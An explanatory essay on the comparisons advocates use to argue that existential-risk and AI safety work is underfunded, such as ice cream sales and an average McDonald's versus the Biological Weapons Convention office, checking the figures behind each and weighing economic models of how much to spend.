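# Spending comparisons as an argument that existential risk work is neglected

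## What the comparisons say and how AI safety advocates use them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Advocates commonly compare the money spent on reducing such risks with the money spent on something else, often something trivial, to argue that the world spends too little on the problem. The two best-known comparisons come from *The Precipice* (2020), a book for general readers by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord.

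In one of them, Ord wrote that the body "responsible for the continued prohibition of bioweapons" has a budget of just $1.4 million a year, "less than the average McDonald's restaurant". He meant the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that has banned such weapons since 1975 and is served by a small UN office, the Implementation Support Unit. The other example covers all dangerous technologies. "We can state with confidence", he wrote, that humanity "spends more on ice cream every year" than on "ensuring that the ...". Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* (2020) included both statements eleven days before the book came out in Britain.

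Ord defines existential risk narrowly. His definition covers extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a dystopia with no way out. Even a terrible dark age would not count if it ended after a thousand years. The definition matters for the comparisons because money that protects people against ordinary disasters does not obviously count as spending on existential risk. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* reported in April 2020 that Ord's rough estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years is one in six. He put the risk from AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and from nuclear war at one in a thousand. The McDonald's comparison therefore concerns one of the biggest dangers on his list.

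Both lines support the claim that a problem is neglected, meaning that few resources already go to it. People who use the word treat neglectedness as a sign of how much more they could achieve by adding resources. They reason that the first researchers and donors in a field take the best opportunities, which leaves less valuable ones for those who come later. A million-dollar gift would increase a $1.4 million budget by about 70% but would barely change total spending on cancer research. People choosing a career face a similar question about where to put decades of work. Ord himself first worked on global health and poverty. He turned to risks to the future late and reluctantly, after concluding that they were "just as real and just as urgent" as present suffering, "yet even more neglected".

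In the book, the comparisons support one step of a longer argument. Ord first argues that an existential catastrophe would be uniquely bad. He then uses the ice cream and restaurant comparisons to show that humanity still does little to prevent one, and goes on to explain why. Protection from extinction is a global public good, so each country can wait for the others to pay. Politicians focus on the short term. People also judge how likely a disaster is by how easily they can remember one, and no one can remember a human extinction.

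Ord also cites evidence other than spending. He told Times Higher Education that researchers do a huge amount of work on climate change, but "only a fraction of it looks at the worst outcomes". A well-funded field can still do very little research on the existential risks within its subject, and a comparison of total budgets would not reveal that.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who brought the term "existential risk" into use, made similar comparisons before Ord. He complained in 2002 that scholars had produced more work on the life habits of the dung fly than on existential risks. In 2013 he repeated the complaint with counts of academic papers, which showed fewer on human extinction than on dung beetles or snowboarding. Ord compared spending rather than scholarly attention, but both men pointed to a very grave subject that receives less than a faintly comic one.

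### How the wording changed in retelling

Ord made his claims easy to repeat. He says in the introduction that he was "ruthless" in cutting jargon and "defensive qualifications" from the main text, and he directs readers who want them to the endnotes and appendices, which make up nearly half the book. Interviewers and journalists mostly repeated the main text.

The staff of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, were among the first to use the comparisons. *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview with Ord, was released two days after *The Precipice* was published in Britain. In the introduction, Robert Wiblin listed sixteen of the 87 facts he had copied out of the book because they surprised him or seemed important. One was that the BWC "has just four employees" and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. He left out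 the $1.4 million figure and gave a staff count instead. Wiblin also told listeners that *The Precipice* would now be the first book he gave to people who wanted to know what his organisation recommends. The episode's page links to a reading group on the book, one of the online programmes of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Newcomers to the movement can therefore come across both comparisons in something close to a syllabus.

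The ice cream line changed more, in ways that affect its meaning. Ord's original sentence is about technologies that people develop. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) changed this to spending on "preventing existential risks", which also includes asteroids and supervolcanoes. It also wrote that Ord "estimates" this, although he stated it "with confidence". An AlterNet article made the comparison twice, first writing that humanity spends fewer "resources" on preventing catastrophe than on ice cream, and later that it spends "much more" on ice cream than on preventing the end of the world.

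Ord also loosened the comparison himself when he opened a seminar at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers. According to Lacey, in *Philosopher Toby Ord on Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, he told the audience that we spend less on "securing our long-term potential" than on ice cream. Lacey called this a "stunning fact". The claim is much wider than the one in the book, because a listener could reasonably count schools, courts and basic science as ways of securing humanity's potential, and the world surely spends more on those than on ice cream.

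The ice cream comparison shows that present spending is low, but not how much higher it should be. Ord also gave the seminar audience a target. He suggested that the world begin with 1% of global GDP, and he gave AlterNet the same figure.

### The forms in AI safety advocacy

Ord's ice cream comparison already covers AI, since he was writing about dangerous technologies and ranks AI as the worst of them. But people who argue for AI safety work can compare safety budgets with something more closely related, capabilities spending. This is the money that goes into making AI systems more powerful, including research, chips and data centres. Ord also made this comparison in the same chapter, setting billions of dollars for improving AI against tens of millions for making it safe.

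Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours made the same comparison in a long 2022 profile of AI risk, estimating that around $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, against billions on advancing capabilities. He was writing for people who had probably spent some time on the organisation's website but did not otherwise know effective altruism. The figures appear under the heading "Neglectedness", between an estimate of the problem's scale (roughly a 10% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe within a century) and a judgement of how solvable it is, so that readers can weigh all three when they decide what to work on.

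Hilton also estimated that around 300 people worldwide worked directly on the problem, with a 90% confidence interval from about 100 to about 1,500. When he posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked how the number could still be so low after AI had been at the top of the movement's agenda for most of a decade. Hilton replied that he had counted strictly, excluding even the time he spent writing the profile. He added that the neglect of AI safety outside the movement was "a key reason why it seems so useful to work on".

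80,000 Hours' 2025 profile *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* compares numbers of people rather than spending. It estimates that a few thousand people now work on major AI risks, and calls this "far, far fewer" than work on climate change or environmental protection. For example, the Nature Conservancy, an American environmental charity, alone has around 3,000 to 4,000 employees. Since the two numbers are similar, the comparison depends on the word "alone" and on how many other environmental organisations the reader thinks there are. 80,000 Hours also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority, a kind of evidence for neglect that doesn't require a comparison with another field.

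Writers on US policy often prefer a ratio. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calculated that the private sector invests roughly $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a public programme that gives researchers resources for AI work. Safety is at most a part of what the programme supports, so the ratio is similar to the safety comparison but does not measure safety spending. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, repeated the figure in an argument for more public research, but called parity between public and private money "unrealistic and unnecessary". It relied instead on another benchmark, the $32 billion that a national commission wanted the government to spend on non-defence AI research by fiscal year 2026. Actual spending has been about a tenth of that.

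Campaign material sometimes makes the comparison without figures. Karl for Congress' *The World Is In Peril* (2026), a US congressional candidate's statement from February, says that trillion-dollar companies are pouring "obscene amounts of cash" into development while paying "lip service" to safety. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has drawn the same contrast in political spending. In a statement that Space Daily quoted, it said that few organised efforts exist to mobilise people who understand the stakes of AI, while "vast resources" have gone to political organisations on the other side. Anthropic is an unusual source for this comparison because it spends heavily on capabilities itself.

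Other advocates choose more serious comparators. Some use military budgets, which one letter compares with spending on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician and economist, used the pandemic. In a lecture at the University of Tasmania in May 2026, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), he drew on the Stanford economist Charles Jones to argue that if it made sense to spend around 4% of GDP to limit deaths from COVID, significant spending against existential risk is not fanciful. The comparison suits his aim of interesting economists in a subject he thinks they have neglected. Unlike ice cream sales, the COVID spending is evidence of what societies will pay for safety, because governments bore the cost in order to save lives.

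In another form of the argument, advocates compare actual spending with the amount that Jones's economic model recommends. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post for effective altruists, summarises his calculation. (Three OOMs, or orders of magnitude, is a factor of a thousand.) US policymakers value a statistical life at around $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Jones uses similar reasoning to recommend spending 1% to 8% of GDP a year on reducing AI's existential risk. Leigh said in the Australian Treasury lecture that some versions of the model justify 1% even when future generations are given no weight.

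*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, follows a similar design. It calculates what a benevolent social planner, an imaginary ruler who looks after everyone's welfare, would pay to eliminate that risk. Even on numbers consistent with the estimate of AI researcher Yann LeCun, one of the lowest in the field, the planner would give up at least 10% of all consumption every year. The paper calls present underinvestment in AI safety "colossal".

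Legislators see a smaller version of the comparison. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wrote for Congress and the executive branch about a "funding gap" at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. IFP lists ways to close the gap, including a larger appropriation for fiscal year 2027, money that the centre's parent agency already holds, and a new foundation to pay for recruitment and industry partnerships. IFP is comparing CAISI's funding with the cost of the work the centre already has to do, and it is writing for the people who set the centre's budget.

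## Checking the figures on both sides

Each of these comparisons depends on two numbers, which rarely come from the same kind of document. Ord took his ice cream figure from a market-research firm, his restaurant figure from a company's annual report and his BWC figure from a UN budget paper. To test a comparison, a reader can check what each number counts, which year it describes, whether it is revenue, cost or a promise, and whether both numbers cover the same length of time.

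Most disputes over these figures are about which spending to count. A narrow count of existential risk spending includes only money aimed specifically at such risks, for example a grant to study whether an engineered pandemic could end civilisation. A broad count adds money that lowers existential risk while serving other aims, such as climate policy or public health. The two totals can differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Either can be right, depending on the question, but a comparison is misleading if someone calculates it with the narrow count and then describes the result in words that fit the broad one.

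The year of a figure matters little for ice cream, because sales grow by only a few per cent annually, but an AI total from 2020 is almost no guide to the total for 2026. A business's revenue differs from its costs whenever it makes a profit. Promised spending is weaker evidence than either, since a government can ask its legislature for money that it never gets.

It is easy to mistake the period a spending figure covers. Someone estimating worldwide government spending on biosecurity (protection against dangerous diseases, natural or deliberate) took a White House figure of $88.2 billion to be one year of US spending. Worldwide spending was very roughly $100 billion a year, so the US seemed to account for about 90% of it. A reader pointed out that the $88.2 billion was a budget request, not a final budget, and that it covered five years, or about $17.6 billion a year. The reader suggested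 using an estimate of about $23 billion for 2023 from the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington research group. That reduced the US share to around a quarter, and the author accepted the correction. The mistake could have affected decisions, because people working on catastrophic pandemics already concentrated on American and British policy, and a 90% share would have seemed to justify that.

The same mistake is easy to make with lists of large sums. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, lists what the world could achieve with one year of much more generous giving. It says $6 billion would quadruple philanthropic funding for reducing nuclear risk "in perpetuity", and $662 billion would double spending on clean energy research until 2050. It also says $1.5 billion would increase funding for AI safety projects tenfold, but doesn't state a period. A reader who divided one of these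 sums by another would be comparing a permanent endowment with a budget for about 25 years, or with what is probably a single year's grants.

### Ice cream

Ord's figure for ice cream, $60 billion in 2018, comes from the research firm IMARC and measures revenue, meaning what buyers paid. IMARC's *Ice Cream Market Size, Share, Trends and Forecast* now puts the market at $80.9 billion for 2025. Mordor Intelligence's *Ice Cream* (2025) estimates $92.5 billion for the same year, and Grand View Research's *Ice Cream Market Size, Share & Trends Analysis Report* estimates $121.35 billion, 50% more than IMARC's figure.

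The industry's own figure is close to IMARC's. The largest ice cream company told investors the market was worth €75 billion in 2024, according to Quartr's *The Magnum Ice Cream Company (MICC) Investor Presentation summary* (2025). That is about $81 billion at the year's average exchange rate. A market report sold by Scotts International gives $85.5 billion for 2024. The estimates already differed when Ord was writing. Refrigerated & Frozen Foods, a trade magazine, reported in January 2019 that Allied Market Research had put the market at $70.8 billion in 2017, well above IMARC's figure for the following year.

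The estimates probably differ partly because firms define the market differently. Grand View, for instance, includes water-based and vegan products. The full reports cost around $4,000 or more, so most people who quote the headline number cannot see how the firm arrived at it. A rising total also does not mean that people are eating more. The report on Scotts International's site shows revenue, in nominal prices, growing by 2% a year from 2019 to 2024 while the volume of ice cream fell.

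Ord's claim still holds on a narrow count of spending. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) put that year's funding for planetary defence, which finds and deflects dangerous asteroids, at $150 million. Grants for AI safety come to perhaps $100 million to $170 million a year, and the BWC's office adds about $2 million. The total is at most a little over $300 million. It leaves out some work on nuclear war and engineered pandemics, but even ten times as much would be only about 4% of IMARC's figure for ice cream. The claim would still be true if every market-research firm had overestimated ice cream sales threefold.

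Ord specifies in an endnote that he is counting only spending aimed at reducing existential risk, which he puts on the order of $100 million a year. He also makes the bolder claim that, leaving climate change aside, even total spending on biosecurity, natural risks, AI and nuclear war is less than the world spends on ice cream.

That bolder claim looks weaker now. If governments spend $100 billion a year on biosecurity, that alone is more than IMARC's figure for ice cream spending but less than Grand View's. However, the $100 billion is a very rough estimate, which the reader who corrected the US figure suspected was too high.

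The comparison with ice cream fails if a broad count includes climate spending. The world puts well over $1 trillion a year into clean energy and other measures that reduce emissions, many times the highest estimate for ice cream. There are good reasons not to count all of it. People need electricity anyway, so much of the money would have gone into power stations of some kind, and most climate policy targets ordinary warming rather than the extreme cases that might threaten humanity's survival. If only clean energy research counts, the total is far less than the world spends on ice cream. Longview's $662 billion, spread evenly over the years to 2050, implies that the world now spends roughly $25 billion a year on this research.

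So whether the claim is true depends on its wording. Ord's original sentence names a purpose, and a listener will naturally think of money spent for that purpose. His looser seminar version would also count spending on schools and courts, so taken literally, it is false.

### McDonald's

The endnote for the other famous comparison gives $1.4 million for the BWC, from its 2019 budget, and $2.8 million for running an average McDonald's, from the company's 2018 annual report. The second number appears to be Ord's own calculation, and it is easy to reproduce. McDonald's (2019) reported that the restaurants it operated itself had sales of $10,012.7 million and expenses of $8,265.9 million in 2018. The company was selling restaurants to franchisees, so the number it operated fell from 3,133 to 2,770 during the year, an average of about 2,950. Dividing by that average gives sales of $3.39 million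 and expenses of $2.80 million per restaurant.

Ord used the restaurant's costs rather than its sales, which is fairer because the BWC's budget is also a cost and sales would have made the gap look bigger. The $2.8 million includes about $1.1 million for food and packaging, $1 million for staff and $0.7 million for rent and other expenses. The treaty office's whole budget was about 40% more than one restaurant's wage bill.

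The word "average" is the weak point, because company-operated restaurants made up only 7% of the 37,855 McDonald's restaurants worldwide at the end of 2018 and were busier than the rest, which franchisees ran. McDonald's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to US regulators, lists franchisees' sales separately because they are not the company's revenue. Those sales came to $86.1 billion, or about $2.5 million per franchised restaurant. The average restaurant across the whole chain sold $2.56 million of food, which is less than Ord's figure for the cost of running one.

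The company's accounts do not include franchisees' costs. If those costs are the same share of sales as in the company's own restaurants, 82.6%, an average McDonald's cost about $2.1 million to run in 2018. The BWC's budget was still smaller, but it was two-thirds of a restaurant's running costs instead of half.

Both figures have grown since. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's explainer *The Next 50 Years* (2025) says the treaty's office has four staff and a budget of about $2.1 million a year. McDonald's chief executive said in an earnings call transcribed by MarketBeat (2026) that sales across the chain were nearly $140 billion in 2025. The Standard's *McDonalds beats quarterly global sales estimates as value bets pay off* reports that the chain had more than 43,400 restaurants at the end of 2024, and another 2,275 opened in 2025. Average sales per restaurant were between $3.1 million and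 $3.2 million, depending on how many closed.

| | 2018–19 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| BWC office, annual budget | $1.4 million | about $2.1 million |
| Average McDonald's, sales | $2.6 million | $3.1–3.2 million |
| Average McDonald's, running cost (if 82.6% of sales) | $2.1 million | $2.5–2.7 million |

The claim is still true on these figures, but only narrowly. The BWC's budget has grown by half since Ord wrote, about twice as fast as sales at an average restaurant. Another increase of the same size would make the claim false unless restaurants' costs rose too.

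The comparison may already be false if one counts voluntary contributions. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says that the European Union has given more than €14 million to support the convention since 2006, mostly to train officials and build capacity in developing countries. That is around $0.7 million or $0.8 million a year. Together with the budget of the convention's office, it comes to nearly $3 million, slightly more than a McDonald's costs. UNODA also lists eighteen countries that have helped with money, events or training material, but does not put a value on their help.

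The larger problem is that the comparison leaves out most spending on protection against biological weapons. The office's four staff in Geneva organise meetings, handle paperwork and advise governments that ask for help. They don't run laboratories, stockpile vaccines or investigate suspected weapons programmes. Governments pay for most practical protection themselves, and the US alone spent about 11,000 times the office's current budget on biosecurity in 2023. Someone who hears only the restaurant comparison could easily think the office's budget is roughly what the world spends on preventing biological attacks. Ord did not say that, and it is wrong by a factor of many thousands. NTI's comparison with the $94 million budget of the equivalent body for chemical weapons is more informative.

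### AI safety

No one publishes a complete account of AI safety spending. The best-documented part is philanthropy, because large donors list their grants. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, reports that Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, went through grant databases and estimated that the world spent a little over $100 million in a year on reducing existential risk from AI. Longview's list implies slightly more. If $1.5 billion would increase funding tenfold for a year, present funding is between $150 million and $170 million, depending on whether the $1.5 billion is the new total or an addition to present funding. Hilton's estimate for 2020 was $50 million, so these figures suggest that grants have at least doubled since.

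Estimates for the US vary much more. The *Statement on AI Inconsistency*, posted on the forum LessWrong, is a draft of the open letter that compares alignment spending with the military budget. It puts the military budget at $800 billion and US spending on alignment and safety below $100 million. An extension of Jones's economic model starts from US spending of roughly $1–2 billion a year, at least ten times as much.

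The two figures almost certainly count different things. For its low figure, the letter cites an article about the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and an earlier overview of the field's funding by McAleese. Those sources cover a small public agency and mostly charitable grants. That spending could not total $1 billion, so the higher figure must include a good deal of other work, such as safety teams inside AI companies or general research on making AI reliable. The letter's question about what "the US" spends also does not always separate the government from American donors and companies. Both figures would be correct if the government spent nothing and industry spent $1 billion.

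Company spending is the hardest part to measure. Companies seldom report safety as a separate cost, and much of what their safety teams use is computing power, which grant databases don't record. Teams may also never receive some of the computing power they are promised. In the discussion under the letter, its author recalled that OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, and that the team kept complaining that it hadn't received what was promised. A count based on announcements would have included the full 20%.

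Even with complete accounts, someone would have to decide what counts as safety spending. DT Next reports that most safety money goes towards aligning AI systems with human needs, understanding how models reach their decisions and finding ways to keep powerful systems under control. A company has commercial reasons to do at least the first two. Customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't embarrass them, and engineers who understand why a model makes mistakes can build a better one.

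Suppose a company spends $200 million a year making its models follow instructions reliably. Counting all of it as safety spending would more than double Longview's implied total for philanthropy, but leaving it out would ignore techniques that may well reduce the risk of catastrophe. One reasonable test is whether the company would have done the work if it weren't worried about catastrophe. Checking whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would mostly count, because few customers pay for it, while training a model to be polite mostly would not. A lot of work falls in between, so one honest analyst's total could easily be several times another's.

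Estimates of capabilities spending are less uncertain, at least relative to the total. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, most of it on chips and data centres. Even if capabilities spending were only $200 billion, a deliberately low figure, it would be more than 1,000 times the grants for AI safety and 100 times the high estimate of $2 billion. The claim that the world spends far more on making AI powerful than on making it safe is therefore as secure as the narrow ice cream claim, but a precise ratio is less secure because changing the definition of safety can change it by a factor of ten.

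A ratio can also mislead when its two figures cover different places. DT Next says that McAleese's $100 million is 0.03% of the spending that Jones's work could justify. That implies a target of around $350 billion, which is a little over 1% of US GDP but about 0.3% of the world's. Since Jones's recommendations begin at 1% of GDP, the newspaper seems to have compared what the world spends with what the US alone should spend. A worldwide target would have made the shortfall about three times larger.

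Hardware can distort the ratio in the other direction. AI safety grants mostly pay for people, while most capabilities spending goes on equipment. The same data centres also serve paying customers and run safety teams' experiments. The ratio would probably be much less dramatic if it compared the number of researchers on each side, or the computing power each group uses.

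## What a small budget does and does not show

Suppose that both figures in a comparison are right, and the world really does spend far less on a risk than on ice cream. That still leaves open how much good more money would do. Effective altruists usually approach that question by multiplying three factors: a problem's importance, its tractability (how much of it extra effort would solve) and its neglectedness. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the approach around 2013 for a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the factors exact definitions in 2014. *Against neglectedness*, a critical essay from 2017, lists them with their units:

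- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiply the three and the percentages cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar, the marginal value of money.

The existing budget affects the last factor because the same gift is a larger percentage of a smaller budget. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* adds that returns probably diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of the budget does the same amount of good. The total good is k × ln(R), where R is the budget and k is a constant that combines importance and tractability. The slope of that curve, k/R, is the marginal value of another dollar. If a field's budget grows from $50 million to $1 billion, the next dollar does a twentieth as much good.

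The value of an extra dollar, k/R, does not depend on how much the world spends on ice cream. If ice cream sales doubled, the comparison would sound twice as damning, but an extra dollar for AI safety would do as much good as before. The comparison does show that people could afford to spend much more on existential risk, and it suggests that their priorities may be odd. Those are reasonable points to make to someone who thinks the money doesn't exist.

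*Everything is neglected*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that spending comparisons can make almost any cause look neglected. Americans alone spend $15 billion a year on ice cream, more than most charitable causes receive. The post recommends comparing only the options a donor is choosing between, such as two kinds of climate project. That advice suits a donor with a fixed sum better than a government, which can raise taxes and so does choose between reducing risks and leaving people more money for their own spending.

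Even the risk budget by itself is weaker evidence than it looks. A field with a twentieth of another's budget is no better a choice if its k is also a twentieth as large. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health but has very few institutes studying its causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* points out more generally that diminishing returns within each field do not guarantee that marginal value is higher in the more neglected one.

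Returns may not diminish at all for some problems. *Against neglectedness* describes problems that bring no benefit until someone solves them completely, such as developing a vaccine. A partly developed vaccine protects nobody, so the last year of work is worth as much as the first. AI safety might be like this, if a nearly safe superhuman system would still be a disaster. In that case, a small budget would mostly show how far the field was from finishing.

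A common mistake with the formula is to judge the importance of a broad problem but measure its neglectedness by only a narrow part of the spending on it. *ITN 201*, a LessWrong post about errors in these estimates, warns against this. An example would be multiplying the value of preventing every engineered pandemic by the neglectedness of a treaty office with a budget of $2.1 million. The US alone spends billions of dollars a year on biosecurity, so the result could be more than a thousand times too high.

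### Comparators closer to the problem

The chemical weapons comparison is more useful than the McDonald's one because it shows what governments already pay for a similar body. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had a budget of about $94 million in 2025, some 45 times that of the BWC office. But its job is different, because it sends out inspectors to check that countries comply and the BWC does not provide for inspections. NTI explains that checking compliance is harder in biology because the relevant skills and equipment are found throughout the economy and mostly have legitimate uses.

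Ord wants to close most of the gap. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that he recommends $80 million a year for the BWC, along with more staff and the power to investigate suspected breaches. The money makes little sense without that power, because four officials could probably use a few million dollars more for training and technical help but couldn't spend $80 million on inspections that no one has authorised. Governments would have to agree to inspections first, and the chemical organisation's budget is a rough guide to what those would cost them.

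Capabilities spending matters because, if companies are racing towards dangerous systems, safety researchers have to solve their problems before the companies get there. In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Lee puts alignment funding at $0.1–0.2 billion a year and capabilities funding at $200–600 billion. Adding $1 billion to each would multiply alignment funding by at least six but increase capabilities funding by at most 0.5%. Lee concludes that a campaign for alignment money would help even if it attracted as much new money to capabilities.

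The spending comparison assumes that money buys comparable progress in alignment and in capabilities. Lee thinks doubling alignment funding would do about as much as halving capabilities funding, or that at worst alignment funding would have to quadruple. One reader replied that the obvious effect of spending more on safety is to speed AI up.

Even in a race, a more lopsided ratio doesn't necessarily make an extra safety dollar more valuable. If success depends on the logarithm of the ratio of safety to capabilities spending, the marginal value of a safety dollar is still k/R, however much companies spend on capabilities. If the chance of success is proportional to the ratio itself, each safety dollar raises it by less as capabilities spending grows, because it changes the ratio by less. A lopsided ratio is therefore a good reason to worry about the race, but a poor guide to how much the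 next safety dollar would help.

### Budgets in proportion to risk

Lee's letter is a later version of the draft statement that compares alignment spending with the US military budget. It tries to use a comparison to work out the right amount to spend, and the idea behind it is sound. A government gets the most from its money when the last dollar spent on each problem does the same amount of good. If spending x on a problem does k log(x) good, its budget should be proportional to k, so a problem half as important and equally tractable should get half as much.

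On the letter's figures, the military gets 8,000 times as much as alignment. Lee argues that anyone who accepts this ratio must believe that AI risk is 8,000 times smaller than military risk. In a footnote, Lee assumes that military threats to the US carry at most an 8% chance of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten by 2100. Dividing by 8,000 gives a 0.001% chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale. The median estimate among superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) was 2.1%, and Lee cites medians of 5% to 12% for AI experts.

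Lee then argues that a sceptic who sees even a 0.05% chance that further study would persuade them of a 2% risk should already put the risk at 0.001% or more, since 0.05% of 2% is 0.001%. A sceptic who puts it lower must therefore be 99.95% confident that the experts are wrong.

If the higher estimate is right and the US spends $1–2 billion on AI safety, the ratio falls to between 400 and 800 to 1. The implied risk rises to 0.01–0.02%, and the sceptic needs to be only 99% to 99.5% confident. That position is much less absurd, although the superforecasters' median is still at least 100 times the implied risk. The result depends just as much on the 8% figure, for which Lee gives no evidence.

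A reader of the earlier draft, the *Statement on AI Inconsistency*, objected that risk alone is not a good way to decide budgets. The author agreed, but argued that spending should be "somewhat proportional" to risk because governments build flood barriers and strengthen buildings against earthquakes for that reason. This leaves out tractability. If two disasters are equally likely but only one is preventable, a government should spend its prevention money on that one.

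In the later letter, Lee deals with tractability by appealing to uncertainty. If there is a 50% chance that extra money works as well against AI risk as against familiar dangers, then on average it works at least half as well. That would justify cutting the AI budget by half, not by a factor of thousands. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects more spending only because no one knows what will work, but it depends on the 50% figure.

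Another critic asked what the money would buy, writing that "concrete plans translate into a budget" and hopes don't. Lee replied by analogy that a military with no defence against an enemy's drone swarms would not respond by slashing its budget. When pressed, Lee suggested better security at AI companies, research grants, and a reserve fund to compensate workers and businesses if governments had to shut AI down. Apart from the reserve fund, these seem unlikely to use more than a small fraction of the military's $800 billion. The letter makes a decent case that $0.1 billion is too little, but hardly any case for a particular larger sum.

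### Estimating the right amount directly

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from what people would pay for their own survival. In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which arrives after about ten years. The person should keep spending on safety until another dollar of it is worth no more than a dollar of consumption. From this Jones derives

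s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income to spend on safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and v is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of their annual consumption. He takes η to be at least 0.01 and δ to be 1%. A $10 million life divided by annual consumption of $56,000 makes v about 180. Multiplying the three gives 1.8% of GDP.

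Jones's fuller calculation assumes that spending can eliminate only half the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. Under these assumptions, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year. Because no one knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. It was zero in about a third of them, mainly those that combined a low risk with ineffective spending. In Gilson's (2026) article for Stanford's business school, Jones said the US should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

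The paper's own figures suggest that these percentages are too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP, and in the model it removes two-thirds of the avoidable risk. Yet Jones values removing all of the avoidable risk at only 60% of one year's GDP, so the spending costs more than twice what even full removal would be worth. He seems to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. If he counted ten years for both, the first dollar would buy about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best budget in his main case would be zero.

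The same correction reduces the simpler estimate from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%, which is still around $56 billion a year and far more than the US spends now. The two results differ so much because they make different assumptions about how effective the spending is, and there is almost no evidence on that. Quite possibly, the first few billion dollars would do a lot of good and 8% of GDP would be a terrible waste. One reader of a summary of the paper feared that even $100 billion a year could make things worse, since people who work on AI risk already accuse one another of increasing it.

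Shulman and Thornley avoid some of this difficulty by starting with a list of things for the US to buy, including vaccines and protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war, and AI safety research. They put the cost at under $400 billion over a decade and judge that these measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after a steep discount for benefits that arrive ten years later.

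The authors acknowledge that the 0.1 points is a judgement, but the programme would still break even at about 0.06 points. They also argue that the pandemic measures, which make up most of the cost, would be worth buying just to prevent another COVID. The AI part has no such additional justification, and it is small, at up to $10 billion for the decade. That is about ten times what they think the world spends now, but less than a three-hundredth of what Jones told Gilson the US should spend.

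A donor could accept all this and still save lives more cheaply elsewhere. The charities GiveWell recommends save a life for roughly $5,000. This isn't comparable to the $10 million in Jones's calculation, which is what Americans would pay to avoid a death, not what it costs to prevent one. A fairer comparison is Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion divided by the lives it would save worldwide. If the spending cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million people on average, at $80,000 each. With their preferred estimate of 0.5 points, the cost is $16,000 each.

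So for a donor who counts only people alive today, the whole programme is a worse buy than GiveWell's charities, though the AI part might not be. The $10 billion for AI would be as cost-effective as those charities if it reduced the risk by 0.04 percentage points, and a donor who also cares about future generations would accept a much smaller reduction. Governments use a different standard, since they already spend millions of dollars per life saved on road safety and clean air for their own citizens.

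### Why a budget might be small

Low spending is a good sign for a new donor only if others have bad reasons for staying away, as 80,000 Hours points out. People can spend little even on things they care about. In *Too Much Dark Money In Almonds* (2019), Scott Alexander added up US spending on candidates, lobbying, think tanks and advocacy groups around the 2018 election and got about $10 billion, less than the $12 billion almond industry, even though Americans care who governs them. Even Bernie Sanders, famous for his small donors, had raised only about $2 per supporter.

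Alexander's main explanation is that people are bad at paying for things that work only if many others pay too. Someone who spends $2 on almonds gets $2 worth of almonds, but $2 given to a candidate achieves nothing unless millions of others give too. Ord makes a similar argument about public goods, and Shulman and Thornley apply it to individuals, arguing that a safer world benefits nearly everyone but hardly anyone gains personally from working for it. If this is why budgets are small, good opportunities remain, and a few people willing to pay could achieve a lot.

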